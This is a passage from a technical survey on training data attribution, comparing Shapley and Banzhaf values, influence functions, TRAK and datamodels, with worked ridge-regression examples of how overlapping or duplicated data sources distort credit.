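
| Dataset | Shapley, accuracy and F1 | Banzhaf, accuracy and F1 | Shapley, accuracy and log-loss | Banzhaf, accuracy and log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On the credit data, examples with high Shapley values for accuracy tended to have low ones for F1. The rankings for accuracy and F1 agreed more closely with Banzhaf values than with Shapley values on seven of the eight datasets, but the rankings for accuracy and log-loss agreed less closely with Banzhaf values on five.

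They explain the first pattern geometrically. They approximate many common scores for a yes-or-no classifier as mixtures of two statistics: how often the model correctly answers yes, and how often it answers yes at all. An example's values for the two statistics give its position on a plane. Choosing a score means choosing a direction on that plane and ranking the examples by how far along it they lie. If all the examples lie close to one line through the origin, a small change in direction rarely changes the ranking.

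Their robustness measure is the average angle one can turn before a given number of pairs swap places, scaled to a maximum of 1. For 500 swaps among the 4,950 pairs in the credit data, it was 0.08 for the Shapley value and 0.82 for Banzhaf. On the Titanic data, the two statistics agreed best about which examples were useful when the training sets were medium-sized, which are the sets Banzhaf emphasises. The analysis does not cover log-loss because it is not a mixture of these statistics.

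Changing the learning method had a smaller effect. With accuracy as the score, Shapley rankings from logistic regression correlated with those from a small neural network at 0.62 to 0.82 on four datasets.

Shapley values are not always arbitrary. Accuracy and F1 measure different things, so someone who cares about only one has no reason to worry that the other gives a different ranking. People can also use Tamine and colleagues' measure to check for the problem before relying on a ranking. The Shapley value's treatment of tiny training sets is harder to defend, because people who ask what their data contributed to a finished model usually have no view about how much a model trained on five examples should count.

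### Copying a source

Even a completely specified v does not determine how to divide the training data into sources. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data, so each gets half of the payment. If one of them submits a second copy under another name, each of the three identical sources gets a third, and that seller collects two-thirds even though the copy adds no new information. A seller who submits k copies in total gets k/(k + 1) of the payment.

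The same happens with partial overlap. If the owner of A in the running example submits it twice, the two copies together get 0.333 instead of 0.30, and B falls from 0.20 to 0.167. With more copies, the owner's total would approach A's train-alone effect of 0.40, and B's value would approach its leave-out effect of 0.10. This is because a copy of A is likely to join before B, so the copies are credited with more of the redundant part, which A and B previously shared equally.

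Complementary sources create a similar problem, but the owner gains by splitting the data rather than copying it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two sources, A and B, that are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets a half. If A's owner divides A into two parts and the behaviour requires both parts as well as B, each of the three sources gets a third, and the owner's share again rises to two-thirds. They conclude that no payment scheme can both give every listed source its exact Shapley value and make it pointless to use false names.

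The difficulty arises even without cheating. A developer investigating misaligned behaviour might count a forum as one source, or count each of its discussion boards separately. Web text also contains many copies that nobody made for gain. The Shapley value gives one answer for each way of dividing up the data, but the axioms don't determine which division to use. If the choice of division is arbitrary, the resulting credit is too.

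Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a dishonest participant in a shared training process can also inflate its measured contribution more subtly, by adding a little synthetic data without reducing the model's accuracy.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use a different semivalue. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that owners never gain credit by copying their data under the Banzhaf value or leave-out effects, provided that copies add nothing and sources never add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the running example, the owner of A would still get a total Banzhaf value of 0.30 after making a copy. But B's value would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, so A's owner could still harm a competitor, and the credits would add up to only 0.45. Leave-out effects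 are harsher, since two honest people who happened to supply the same data would both get zero.

The Banzhaf value also removes the reward for splitting complements, but only in its raw form. If an owner splits a necessary source into three parts, the owner's total falls from 1/2 to 3/8. If a marketplace rescales the values to add up to the full payment, the owner's share rises to 3/4.

Another approach keeps the Shapley formula but changes v. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tests this on handwritten digits. One party supplied images of 0 and 8. The other supplied images of 2 and 8, then added four copies of its dataset. When the score was accuracy, the copier's combined Shapley value rose with each copy and the other party's fell. With a specially designed score, the two parties received equal credit regardless of the number of copies.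 But these credits are Shapley values of the new score, so they no longer divide up the model's accuracy.

A marketplace could also calculate values for individual examples and add them up for each owner. Moving examples between accounts would then not change their total value. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, propose a group value designed to defeat manipulation by regrouping, which they call a *shell company attack*. Burnat and Davidson point out that it protects against regrouping a fixed collection of data, but not against adding copies or paraphrases.

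Burnat and Davidson deal with copies by putting similar examples into clusters. Each cluster counts as one source and contributes a standard version of its contents, so ten copies have no more effect on the calculation than one. In tests with artificial data, a cheater who used duplicates and near-duplicates received 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times with clustering.

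Clustering does not fully solve the problem of the two sellers with identical data, because all three copies would go into the same cluster. Someone must still decide how to divide the cluster's payment, and an equal split between names would again give the copier two-thirds. Burnat and Davidson's guarantee therefore requires that extra names not affect how payments are divided within a cluster. It also requires that the cheating leave the clusters unchanged.

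If the similarity threshold for putting two examples in the same cluster is too strict, paraphrases go undetected, but if it is too loose, honest contributors with similar data lose their separate credit. The best threshold differed between images and text in their experiments. If an owner splits a dataset into parts that don't resemble each other, similarity can't be used to link them, so the marketplace would have to check who owns the accounts or charge a fee per account.

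## What do influence functions measure when sources overlap?

Shapley values and other semivalues need the scores of many trained models. An influence function needs only the finished model, so people can use it on models that are too expensive to retrain. It estimates how fast the behaviour score changes as a source is given less weight in training, then extrapolates at that rate to the source's complete removal. This extrapolation can be inaccurate when sources overlap.

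### Deriving the formula

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the total loss J(θ), which measures how badly the model fits its training data. Let L_A(θ) be the part of the loss that comes from source A. If a developer reduces A's importance by a fraction t, training minimises J(θ) − t·L_A(θ). Ordinary training is t = 0, and t = 1 removes A.

At the lowest point of a smooth curve, the slope is zero. The best weights for each t, written θ(t), therefore satisfy

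∇J(θ(t)) − t·∇L_A(θ(t)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each weight. The equation holds for every t, so the left side does not change as t changes. Differentiating it at t = 0 gives

H·θ′(0) − ∇L_A = 0, and so θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L_A

Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the slopes of J change as the weights move. To get from the weights to the behaviour score f, multiply by the gradient of f:

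estimated change in the score when A is removed = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_A

Each factor has a plain meaning:

- ∇L_A, the training gradient, measures how hard A pulls on the weights. At the optimum all the pulls cancel, so removing A lets the weights move.
- H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, converts that pull into a distance. Where the loss curves steeply, the weights move only a little.
- ∇f, the behaviour gradient, measures how much the score changes when the weights move that way.

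Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, use the opposite sign because they increase the example's weight instead of reducing it. Their main assumptions are that the loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The change must also be small, since the formula extends a straight line from t = 0.

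### Two identical sources

The formula is easy to check by hand for ridge regression, which is ordinary line-fitting with a penalty on large weights. The model here has one weight, θ, and training minimises the sum of ½(y − θx)² over all observations, plus a penalty of ½θ². Sources A and B are identical, with nine observations each, all at x = 1 and y = 1.

With n such observations, the best weight is n/(n + 1). The score is the fitted value at x = 1, which is 9/10 = 0.900 with one source and 18/19 = 0.947 with both. Removing one source lowers the score by 0.047.

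For the influence estimate, the behaviour gradient is 1. The Hessian is 19, with 1 from each observation and 1 from the penalty. The fitted value is 1/19 below each observation, so A's training gradient is −9/19. Multiplying the two gradients and dividing by the Hessian gives −9/361, an estimated fall of 0.025, which is about half the true fall.

This model has a single optimum and reaches it exactly, so the only assumption that fails is that the change is small. The error grows with the amount of data removed:

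| Observations removed | True fall | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0029 | 0.0028 |
| 9 (one source) | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| 18 (both sources) | 0.947 | 0.050 |

The formula keeps the Hessian fixed at 19, but removing A lowers it to 10, and removing both sources lowers it to 1. The weight therefore moves much further than the formula predicts.

The error in the last row comes partly from the size of the change, not only from overlap. If A were the only source, removing it would still remove all the data, and the formula would predict a fall of 0.09 when the true fall would be 0.90.

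### Why the scores add up

The influence estimate for a group of sources is the sum of its members' estimates, so the estimate for two identical sources is always exactly twice the estimate for one. This is because the behaviour gradient and the inverse Hessian come from the finished model and are the same for every source. Only the training gradient differs, and the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients.

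Real leave-out effects do not add up like this, because their sum includes synergy twice and omits redundancy. The sum equals the effect of removing both sources only if redundancy equals synergy. Additive scores are therefore correct only if the net overlap between any two sources, redundancy minus synergy, is zero. In the ridge example, the net overlap is 0.900 + 0.900 − 0.947 = 0.853.

Overlap affects the individual scores. Adding B cuts the estimate for A from 0.09 to 0.025, because the model has already learned most of A's content from B. But an irrelevant source would also get a low score, so the scores alone don't show whether a source is redundant or irrelevant.

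Complementary sources cause a similar problem. Suppose the model has two weights, source A trains only the first and source B only the second, and the score is their product. With nine observations per source and the same penalty, each weight is 0.9 and the score is 0.81. Removing either source or both reduces the score to zero, but influence functions estimate a fall of only 0.081 for each source and 0.162 for the pair.

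*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) lists additivity as a desirable property because it makes searching easy. To find the 100 examples whose removal should have the largest effect, you can take the 100 with the highest scores.

### What the estimate means in a deep network

Deep networks also break the other assumptions. They usually have many equally good weight settings, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that H may then have no inverse, or have downward curvature in some directions, which leaves the classical formula undefined. In practice, researchers replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small constant called damping so that it has an inverse.

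The result is a number, but it was unclear for some time what the number estimated. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated by training a network, removing one random example at a time in 20 separate trials, and comparing the estimates with retraining. They divided the discrepancy into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different optimum from the one that continued training would reach.
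- Damping holds the weights close to where they were.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the network whichever example is missing.
- The formula extends a straight line.
- Software can only approximate the inverse of such a large matrix.

The first three parts were the largest. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity, which they called the *proximal Bregman response function*. It is the result of training the network to do worse on the removed example while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch and 0.98 with this quantity. For ResNet-20, a larger image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81.

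This became a standard justification for the method. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) relied on it for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents it as the remedy for the original formula's poor performance.

Later work has partly restored the connection with retraining. According to *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a low correlation can reflect noise, since removing one example usually has less effect than the randomness of training. The paper also proves that influence functions and *unrolled differentiation* converge after long enough training, even if the loss has many low points. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of a slight change in an example's weight through every step of training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training steps shrink at a suitable rate and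 that the network settles in a local minimum, and it ignores movement in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on the concrete dataset, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training.

Unrolled differentiation has its own advantages. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that it does not require training to have converged. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) adds that influence functions cannot account for when an example appeared, and treat the final weights as optimal for all stages of training at once. This is a serious limitation for a model pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on something else.

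The scores are still additive, because unrolled differentiation also measures the rate of change for a very small change in weight. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error was minor for single examples but rose sharply when they removed more of the data. This accounts for all of the error in the ridge example, and it is likely to matter when the sources are entire datasets.

### Rescaling each score

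Rubinstein and Hopkins correct part of this error by using the Hessian of the data that would remain. For source A in the ridge example, this Hessian is 10 instead of 19, and the estimate becomes (9/19)/10 = 0.047, which is exactly right. For many simple models, the correction doesn't require inverting a new matrix, only multiplying the ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's share of the curvature. Here h is 9/19, so the multiplier is 1.9.

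They tested the method with logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, on five tasks involving images, email and sound. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, some at random and some in clusters of similar examples, and refitted the model each time. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the rescaled ones were mostly close to the actual effects. On the task of separating cats from dogs, the ordinary estimates did not rank the groups correctly.

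To estimate the effect of removing a group, however, they add up the rescaled scores. For the two ridge sources together, this gives 0.095, a tenth of the true fall. The sum is also too low within a single source. The method normally scores individual examples, and the scores of A's nine observations add up to 0.026 instead of 0.047 because those observations duplicate one another. Their theorem about the method's accuracy assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated ways, which is plausible for varied data with many features but false for copies.

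### Adding a term for interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give up additivity. They keep the usual estimate of how far the weights move, but allow for the curvature of the score:

estimated change = ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

Here δ is the estimated change in the weights when the group is removed, and H_f is the Hessian of the score. For a group of two sources, A and B, δ is δ_A + δ_B, so the second term contains a cross term, δ_Aᵀ H_f δ_B, that depends on both. When the score is a loss, a positive cross term means that A and B affect the loss in similar ways. For binary classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ.

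They compared the method with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples that they expected to be difficult. The method ranked the groups more accurately than the ordinary estimate in all six, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.67.

They also used it to choose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. The method picks one example at a time and marks down candidates that resemble those already chosen. It averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection. Taking the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores, which additivity makes convenient, averaged 57.3, worse than random selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary influence scores gave 19.4% and the new method 52.7%.

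This is good evidence that the term helps to rank groups and avoid repetition. The term is less reliable for measuring how much two sources overlap. Interactions can arise because the score depends nonlinearly on the weights or because the weights depend nonlinearly on the data, and the new term accounts only for the first.

In the ridge example, the score is the weight itself, so H_f is zero and the prediction for removing both sources remains 0.050. If the score is instead the squared error at x = 1 and y = 1, the term raises the predicted effect from 0.005 to 0.008, but the true effect is 0.997. In the complements example, the term correctly lowers the predicted fall for the pair, because removing the second source does less damage once the first is gone, but it lowers it by only 0.008, while the true reduction is 0.81.

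In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and two colleagues proposed a correction for the other place, which adds a second-order term for the weights. Heo and colleagues found it unstable. A second-order expansion does not help much in the ridge example either. It predicts a fall of 0.097 for both sources, and about 43 terms would be needed to get within 10% of the true value.

### Using the curvature of the whole group

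Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, account for the curvature that disappears with the removed examples. They also divide each group into clusters and adjust the weight of each cluster's contribution, since a group's total can be close to zero when large effects cancel. In tests on three models, accounting for this curvature improved on the ordinary estimate even when each group was a single cluster. Splitting each group into two clusters raised the share of variation explained (R²) further, from 0.891 to 0.945 with 30% of a set of dog and fish pictures removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 with 1% of CIFAR-10 removed. They measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function and used random groups, so these tests did not measure how well the method predicts retraining without a set of near-copies.

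In the ridge example, the correction is exact. Removing both sources reduces the curvature from 19 to 1, so the predicted fall is (18/19)/1 = 0.947.

| Method | Fall without one source | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.047 | 0.947 |
| Ordinary influence | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Rescaled influence | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Influence with the group's curvature | 0.047 | 0.947 |

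Scoring a group of sources together requires a new calculation for every group, and it gives a score for the group rather than for each source. Even a perfect version would only reproduce the values of v(S) that retraining gives. Those values do not determine how much of the score is unique to A, because they provide only three equations for four unknowns.

### Does integrated influence recover shared information?

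Yang and colleagues make the bolder claim that their method, integrated influence, captures both the information a source shares with others and its unique information. The method changes the labels of examples instead of removing the examples. It starts from a baseline dataset with the same inputs but uninformative labels, gradually moves the labels to their true values, and adds up each example's effect along the way. The contributions sum to the difference in score between the baseline and the real model.

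With zero as the baseline label, each ridge source gets 9/19 = 0.474, and the two add up to 0.947. This seems a much better answer than 0.025 each, and it equals the Shapley value. The ordinary influence function is the special case in which the baseline labels are the model's own predictions. The labels then move only 1/19 as far, so each source gets 0.025 again.

Yang and colleagues usually generate baseline labels with a model instead of using zero. They train the finished model for a few more rounds to do worse on the query while keeping its training loss low, then use its predictions as the baseline labels. To test the scores, they summed them over random subsets of examples and checked how well the sums predicted the losses of models trained on those subsets. In a linear regression with noisy training labels and a nearly noise-free test, the rank correlation was 0.77 for integrated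 influence and 0.42 for the influence function. With handwritten digits and 5,000 retrained models, both methods did poorly, at 0.16 and 0.10 respectively. Integrated influence was also slightly better at finding mislabelled images.

These tests support the method as a predictor, but none of them separates shared from unique information. The method can't separate them either, because it gives each example only one number. Two unrelated sources that each added 0.474 to the score would get the same result as the two copies.

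The agreement with the Shapley value also depends on the symmetry between A and B. If B had only one observation, integrated influence would give A 0.818 and B 0.091, while their Shapley values would be 0.655 and 0.255. Integrated influence divides the shared part in proportion to each source's number of observations, which may not be what someone wants.

Setting a label to zero is different from removing the example. If A's labels are all zero and B's are all one, the fitted value is 0.474, because A contradicts B. Without A it would be 0.900. In ridge regression, the fitted value is a weighted sum of the labels, so the effects of changing them always add up exactly, and there is no overlap by this measure between any two sources, even exact copies.

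## What do datamodels measure, and can they represent overlap?

Researchers fit datamodels to the results of many actual training runs, whereas influence functions use one finished model to estimate what retraining would do. Some of those runs include source A without source B and others include both, so the results contain information about overlap. The form of the fitted function determines whether it preserves that information.

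### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training sources.
2. Train a model on the subset and record the behaviour score.
3. Repeat this many times, setting some of the results aside for testing.
4. Fit a function that predicts the score from which sources were included.

The simplest choice is a linear function:

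predicted score = θ₀ + θ_A z_A + θ_B z_B + …

Here z_A is 1 if A was in the subset and 0 otherwise. The coefficient θ_A is the amount A adds to the prediction, whatever else is in the subset.

Ilyas and colleagues treated each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 as a source and trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the images. This was feasible because each network took only 17 seconds to train on one chip and they could reuse the same networks for every query image. They scored behaviour by the *margin*, the network's raw output for the correct label minus its highest raw output for a wrong one. They fitted 50,000 coefficients per query image with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Regression without the penalty gave worse predictions from 300,000 networks than LASSO gave from 10,000.

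On new random halves of the data, the correlation between the predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99. This figure pools many query images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, but the relation also held within the individual images that the researchers plotted. They then removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, which was a harder test because the datamodels had been fitted only to half-sized sets. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a set of satellite images.

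### TRAK and the linear datamodelling score

Few developers could carry out hundreds of thousands of training runs for a language model. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that needs at most about a hundred. TRAK treats each network as if its output changed linearly with its weights, so that a formula similar to an influence function applies. It compresses the gradients by random projection to make the calculation manageable, averages the results over several networks, and shrinks small scores to zero. Each network trains on a different random subset of the data, partly so that the method handles duplicated examples better.

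To compare methods, Park and colleagues defined the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS). For one query, the procedure is:

1. Draw random subsets of equal size and train models on each.
2. Predict each subset's result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

The LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries. TRAK's LDS was about 0.36 on CIFAR-10 with 100 networks. The correlation is calculated separately for each query, so differences between easy and hard queries can't raise the LDS as they can the 0.99 figure. TRAK predicted about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

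Scores can get a high LDS without being unique contributions. In the running example, the train-alone effects (0.40 and 0.30), the Shapley values (0.30 and 0.20) and the leave-out effects (0.20 and 0.10) all rank the four possible training sets correctly, so each pair would get a perfect rank correlation. Adding the same amount to every source's score also leaves the LDS unchanged, because the subsets it uses are all the same size and every prediction rises equally.

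Regression on subsets of equal size has a similar problem, because raising every coefficient by the same amount and lowering θ₀ to compensate leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues used such subsets, so the LASSO penalty determined which of the equally accurate sets of coefficients they obtained.

Methods that predict about equally well can give different scores. Park and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.26 between TRAK and datamodel scores among training images with a non-zero datamodel coefficient. Estimation noise probably explains some of the disagreement. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the straight-line approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, and that compressing the gradients too much can make TRAK unreliable.

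TRAK can still find training data that affects a model's behaviour. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on short texts and tested facts it had learned from them. Retraining without the texts that stated those facts lowered accuracy on the facts by 12%, while retraining without the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 34%. This may be because the model combines sources. For example, it could infer which country has the largest pyramid from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt.

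### How the coefficients depend on the inclusion rate

Suppose now that each source enters a subset independently, with an inclusion rate of a. The best-fitting coefficient for A is then the average score with A minus the average score without it. In the running example, v(A) is 0.40, v(B) is 0.30 and v(A and B) is 0.50, so:

- average with A = 0.40(1 − a) + 0.50a = 0.40 + 0.10a
- average without A = 0.30a
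- θ_A = 0.40 − 0.20a

By the same steps, θ_B = 0.30 − 0.20a. When a is close to 0, A usually appears without B, so A's coefficient approaches the train-alone effect. When a is close to 1, B is nearly always present, so A's coefficient approaches the leave-out effect. When a is one half, A's coefficient equals the Banzhaf value.

| Inclusion rate | A | B | Each of two duplicates | Each of two complements |
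|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

In terms of the PID atoms, this is the earlier formula for semivalues, with a weight of 1 − a on joining first:

θ_A = U_A + (1 − a)R + aS

As the rate a rises from 0 to 1, the coefficient includes less redundancy (R) and more synergy (S), so it falls by R − S, the net overlap. Comparing coefficients at two rates therefore reveals the net overlap. Duplicates and complements look identical at a rate of 0.5 but very different at 0.1 or 0.9.

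This check can fail with more sources because, as Heidari and colleagues point out, interactions of the same order can cancel. If A overlaps with B by 0.20 and complements C by the same amount, A's coefficient is the same at every rate, as it would be if A did not interact with either source.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the datamodel fitted for one query image at an inclusion rate of 10% gave its largest coefficients to a set of near-duplicates that the 50% datamodel did not identify. Ilyas and colleagues explain this with the example of a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. At a high rate, every subset contains many similar pictures, so no single one seems to matter. At a low rate, some subsets lack the whole group, so the datamodel can spread the group's effect over its members. They expect a high rate to work better for an unusual query that depends on only a few training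 images.

However, the coefficients need not add up to the group's effect. With ten exact copies, each coefficient is the full effect times (1 − a)⁹. At a rate of 0.5, the ten coefficients add up to 2% of the full effect, as the Banzhaf values do, but at a rate of 0.1 they add up to 387%.

### Why a linear function can fit well despite overlap

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves this result for any number of sources. The best linear coefficient for a source is the average effect of adding it to a random set drawn at the chosen inclusion rate. The proof also shows what a linear datamodel leaves out.

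Harmonic analysis rewrites v as a sum of patterns, one for each group of sources, that are uncorrelated with each other across random subsets. At a rate of one half, let x_A be +1 if A is included and −1 if it is not. The running example becomes

v = 0.30 + 0.15x_A + 0.10x_B − 0.05x_A x_B

A linear datamodel keeps the first three terms and drops the last. (Including A moves x_A from −1 to +1, so 0.15 here corresponds to the coefficient of 0.30 above.) Its average squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the variance of the score is 0.035. The datamodel therefore explains 93% of the variance, even though the net overlap is 0.20, or 40% of the full score. Accurate prediction on random subsets is thus weak evidence that sources do not overlap.

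Saunshi and colleagues also estimated the dropped part without fitting a datamodel, by training networks on partly overlapping subsets and comparing their outputs. The dropped part was less than 10% of the total for almost half of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This total includes the constant term, so the percentage can be low for a query that nearly every network classifies confidently, even if the training images interact. It would be only 2% for the running example. The linear fit was worst for images near the boundary between two labels.

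The dropped part can matter far more for large groups. Suppose a model answers a query correctly whenever its training set contains at least six of 11 related examples. If each example is included with probability 0.9, adding or removing one rarely changes the answer, so each coefficient is about 0.0015 and all 11 add up to 0.016. Yet removing all 11 examples lowers the share of correct answers from almost 100% to zero. Saunshi and colleagues proved that in threshold cases like this, the gap between a group's effect and the sum of its members' effects can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

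They suggest that the choice of score helps explain why such gaps are hard to see in practice. If the probability of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as related examples are added, its log-odds rise in a straight line, and the coefficients add up exactly. The margin that Ilyas and colleagues used behaves much like log-odds. A linear datamodel could therefore predict margins very well even if the same sources overlapped heavily in their effect on the share of correct answers.

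### Adding interaction terms

A datamodel can represent overlap if it includes products of the inclusion variables. For the running example, the weighted sum used earlier to derive the Shapley value already has this form:

v = 0.40z_A + 0.30z_B − 0.20z_A z_B

A negative product term means net redundancy, and a positive one means net synergy. The CIFAR-10 training images form more than a billion pairs, and each pair could have its own term, so researchers need some way to find the important groups.

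*ProxySPEX* does this with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree checks whether particular examples were in the subset, so a path that checks two examples can capture their joint effect. The method then converts the trees into a list of interactions and keeps the largest. It works best when large groups interact only if smaller groups within them do too. Its developers observed this pattern among the words and image patches in models' inputs.

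To study training data, they reused the results of the 300,000 CIFAR-10 runs and looked for interactions between training images that affected 60 test images. When the training images were of the same class as the test image, they counted positive product terms as synergy and negative ones as redundancy. If a group included an image from another class, they reversed the signs, because such images usually lower the margin. They call this rule a heuristic and report that it once labelled redundant pictures of birds as synergistic, because larger groups containing them also interacted.

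A more basic reason for caution is that the product term for two images is a long extrapolation. Strictly speaking, it compares models trained on just those two images, one of them or neither, but all the runs used 25,000 images. *ProxySPEX* also reports improvements in accuracy of about 15% to 25% over linear methods, but these come from tests on input features rather than training data.

### Sums of products

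Heidari and colleagues use *tensor networks*, which build a large table of numbers from a few small ones. Here the large table contains the score for every possible training set. In one version, the datamodel is a sum of products, with one factor for each source. This can represent both extreme cases compactly:

- complements: 0.50 z_A z_B
- duplicates: 0.50 − 0.50(1 − z_A)(1 − z_B)

The product in the second formula is 1 only when both sources are absent. Ten duplicates need one product of ten factors, whereas writing the same function with ordinary interactions takes 1,023 terms. A datamodel limited to pairwise interactions could not represent this function. A second version multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per source, and works best when interchangeable sources are next to each other in the chain.

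The main test used the arithmetic task from the first section, in which a model must combine several steps. The task had 24 groups of training data. Each problem required two steps that depended on which groups the model was trained on, and three interchangeable groups taught each step. Heidari and colleagues trained a small language model on each of up to 1,024 random subsets of the groups, out of about 16.8 million possible subsets. They then tested how well different datamodels predicted the results for new subsets, and for removing all three groups that taught a step.

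| Datamodel | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | Error for removing a whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely helped the linear datamodel, which suggests that its form limited its accuracy more than a lack of data did. The tensor networks predicted results for new random subsets far better. Their advantage was smaller when a whole step was removed, where the chain version roughly halved the linear datamodel's error. Removing a whole step is the more relevant test for a developer who wants to delete every source of a behaviour, and it is also further from the random half-sized subsets used for fitting.

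This task was designed to contain structure that tensor networks represent well, and the gains were smaller on more ordinary data. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on subsets of facts about sport and music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation in results, one with pairwise terms explained 57%, and a tensor network explained 67%. Averaging several tensor networks raised this to 73%. On a news classification task, the chain version of the tensor network reduced the relative error in estimated Shapley values only from 0.36 to 0.33, and simpler datamodels did better when compared over a wider range of training-run counts.

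### Would a perfect datamodel settle the matter?

A perfect datamodel would supply v(S) for every set of sources, so it would show what would have happened if a developer had removed any combination of them. But someone would still have to decide how to summarise these values as a contribution from each source.

Heidari and colleagues show how to get several familiar summaries from one curve, which gives A's average effect at each inclusion rate. The Banzhaf value is the curve's height at one half, the leave-out effect is its height at 1, and the Shapley value is its average height from 0 to 1. With ten exact copies, each copy's share of the total effect is 0.2% by the Banzhaf value, 0% by the leave-out effect and 10% by the Shapley value. *ProxySPEX* lists formulas for converting a single fitted function into ten measures of individual effects and interactions.

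Interaction terms don't remove the choice either, although the expansion into products is mathematically unique. It is unique only once someone has decided to build the function from terms that mean "A *and* B are present". Another of the ten measures uses terms that mean "A *or* B is present". Both describe the running example exactly:

| Term for the pair | A | B | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are present | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
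| A or B is present | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first version gives each source its train-alone effect and subtracts the overlap, while the second gives each source its leave-out effect and lists the overlap separately. They make identical predictions for every training set, so no further training run could distinguish between them.

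## How much does the answer depend on the behaviour measured and the training run?

Every v(S) in the previous sections depends on the behaviour score and the training process, so changing either one can change the contributions of the same sources. Training also involves chance, so repeated runs give a range of results even when both are fixed.

### Different questions or inaccurate answers

For a given specification of behaviour score, change to the data and training process, Li and colleagues define the influence of a training example on a query q as

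influence = average of [ B(q; changed model) − B(q; original model) ]

B is the behaviour score. We get the changed model by making the change to the example and then running the training process. The average is over the randomness of training.

Two methods with different specifications can disagree even if both are exactly right. If they disagree under the same specification, at least one is inaccurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

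The same number can also be an exact answer to one question and a poor answer to another. In the ridge regression example, the influence estimate was exactly the rate at which the score falls as a source starts to lose weight, but it greatly underestimated how far the score falls when the source is removed.

Common methods differ in at least one part of their specification:

| Method | Usual behaviour score | Change | Training process |
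|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | loss on the query | give the example more weight | one training step |
| TracIn | loss on the query | give the example more weight | steps added up over saved checkpoints |
| Influence function | loss on the query | give the example very slightly more weight | re-optimise near the finished model |
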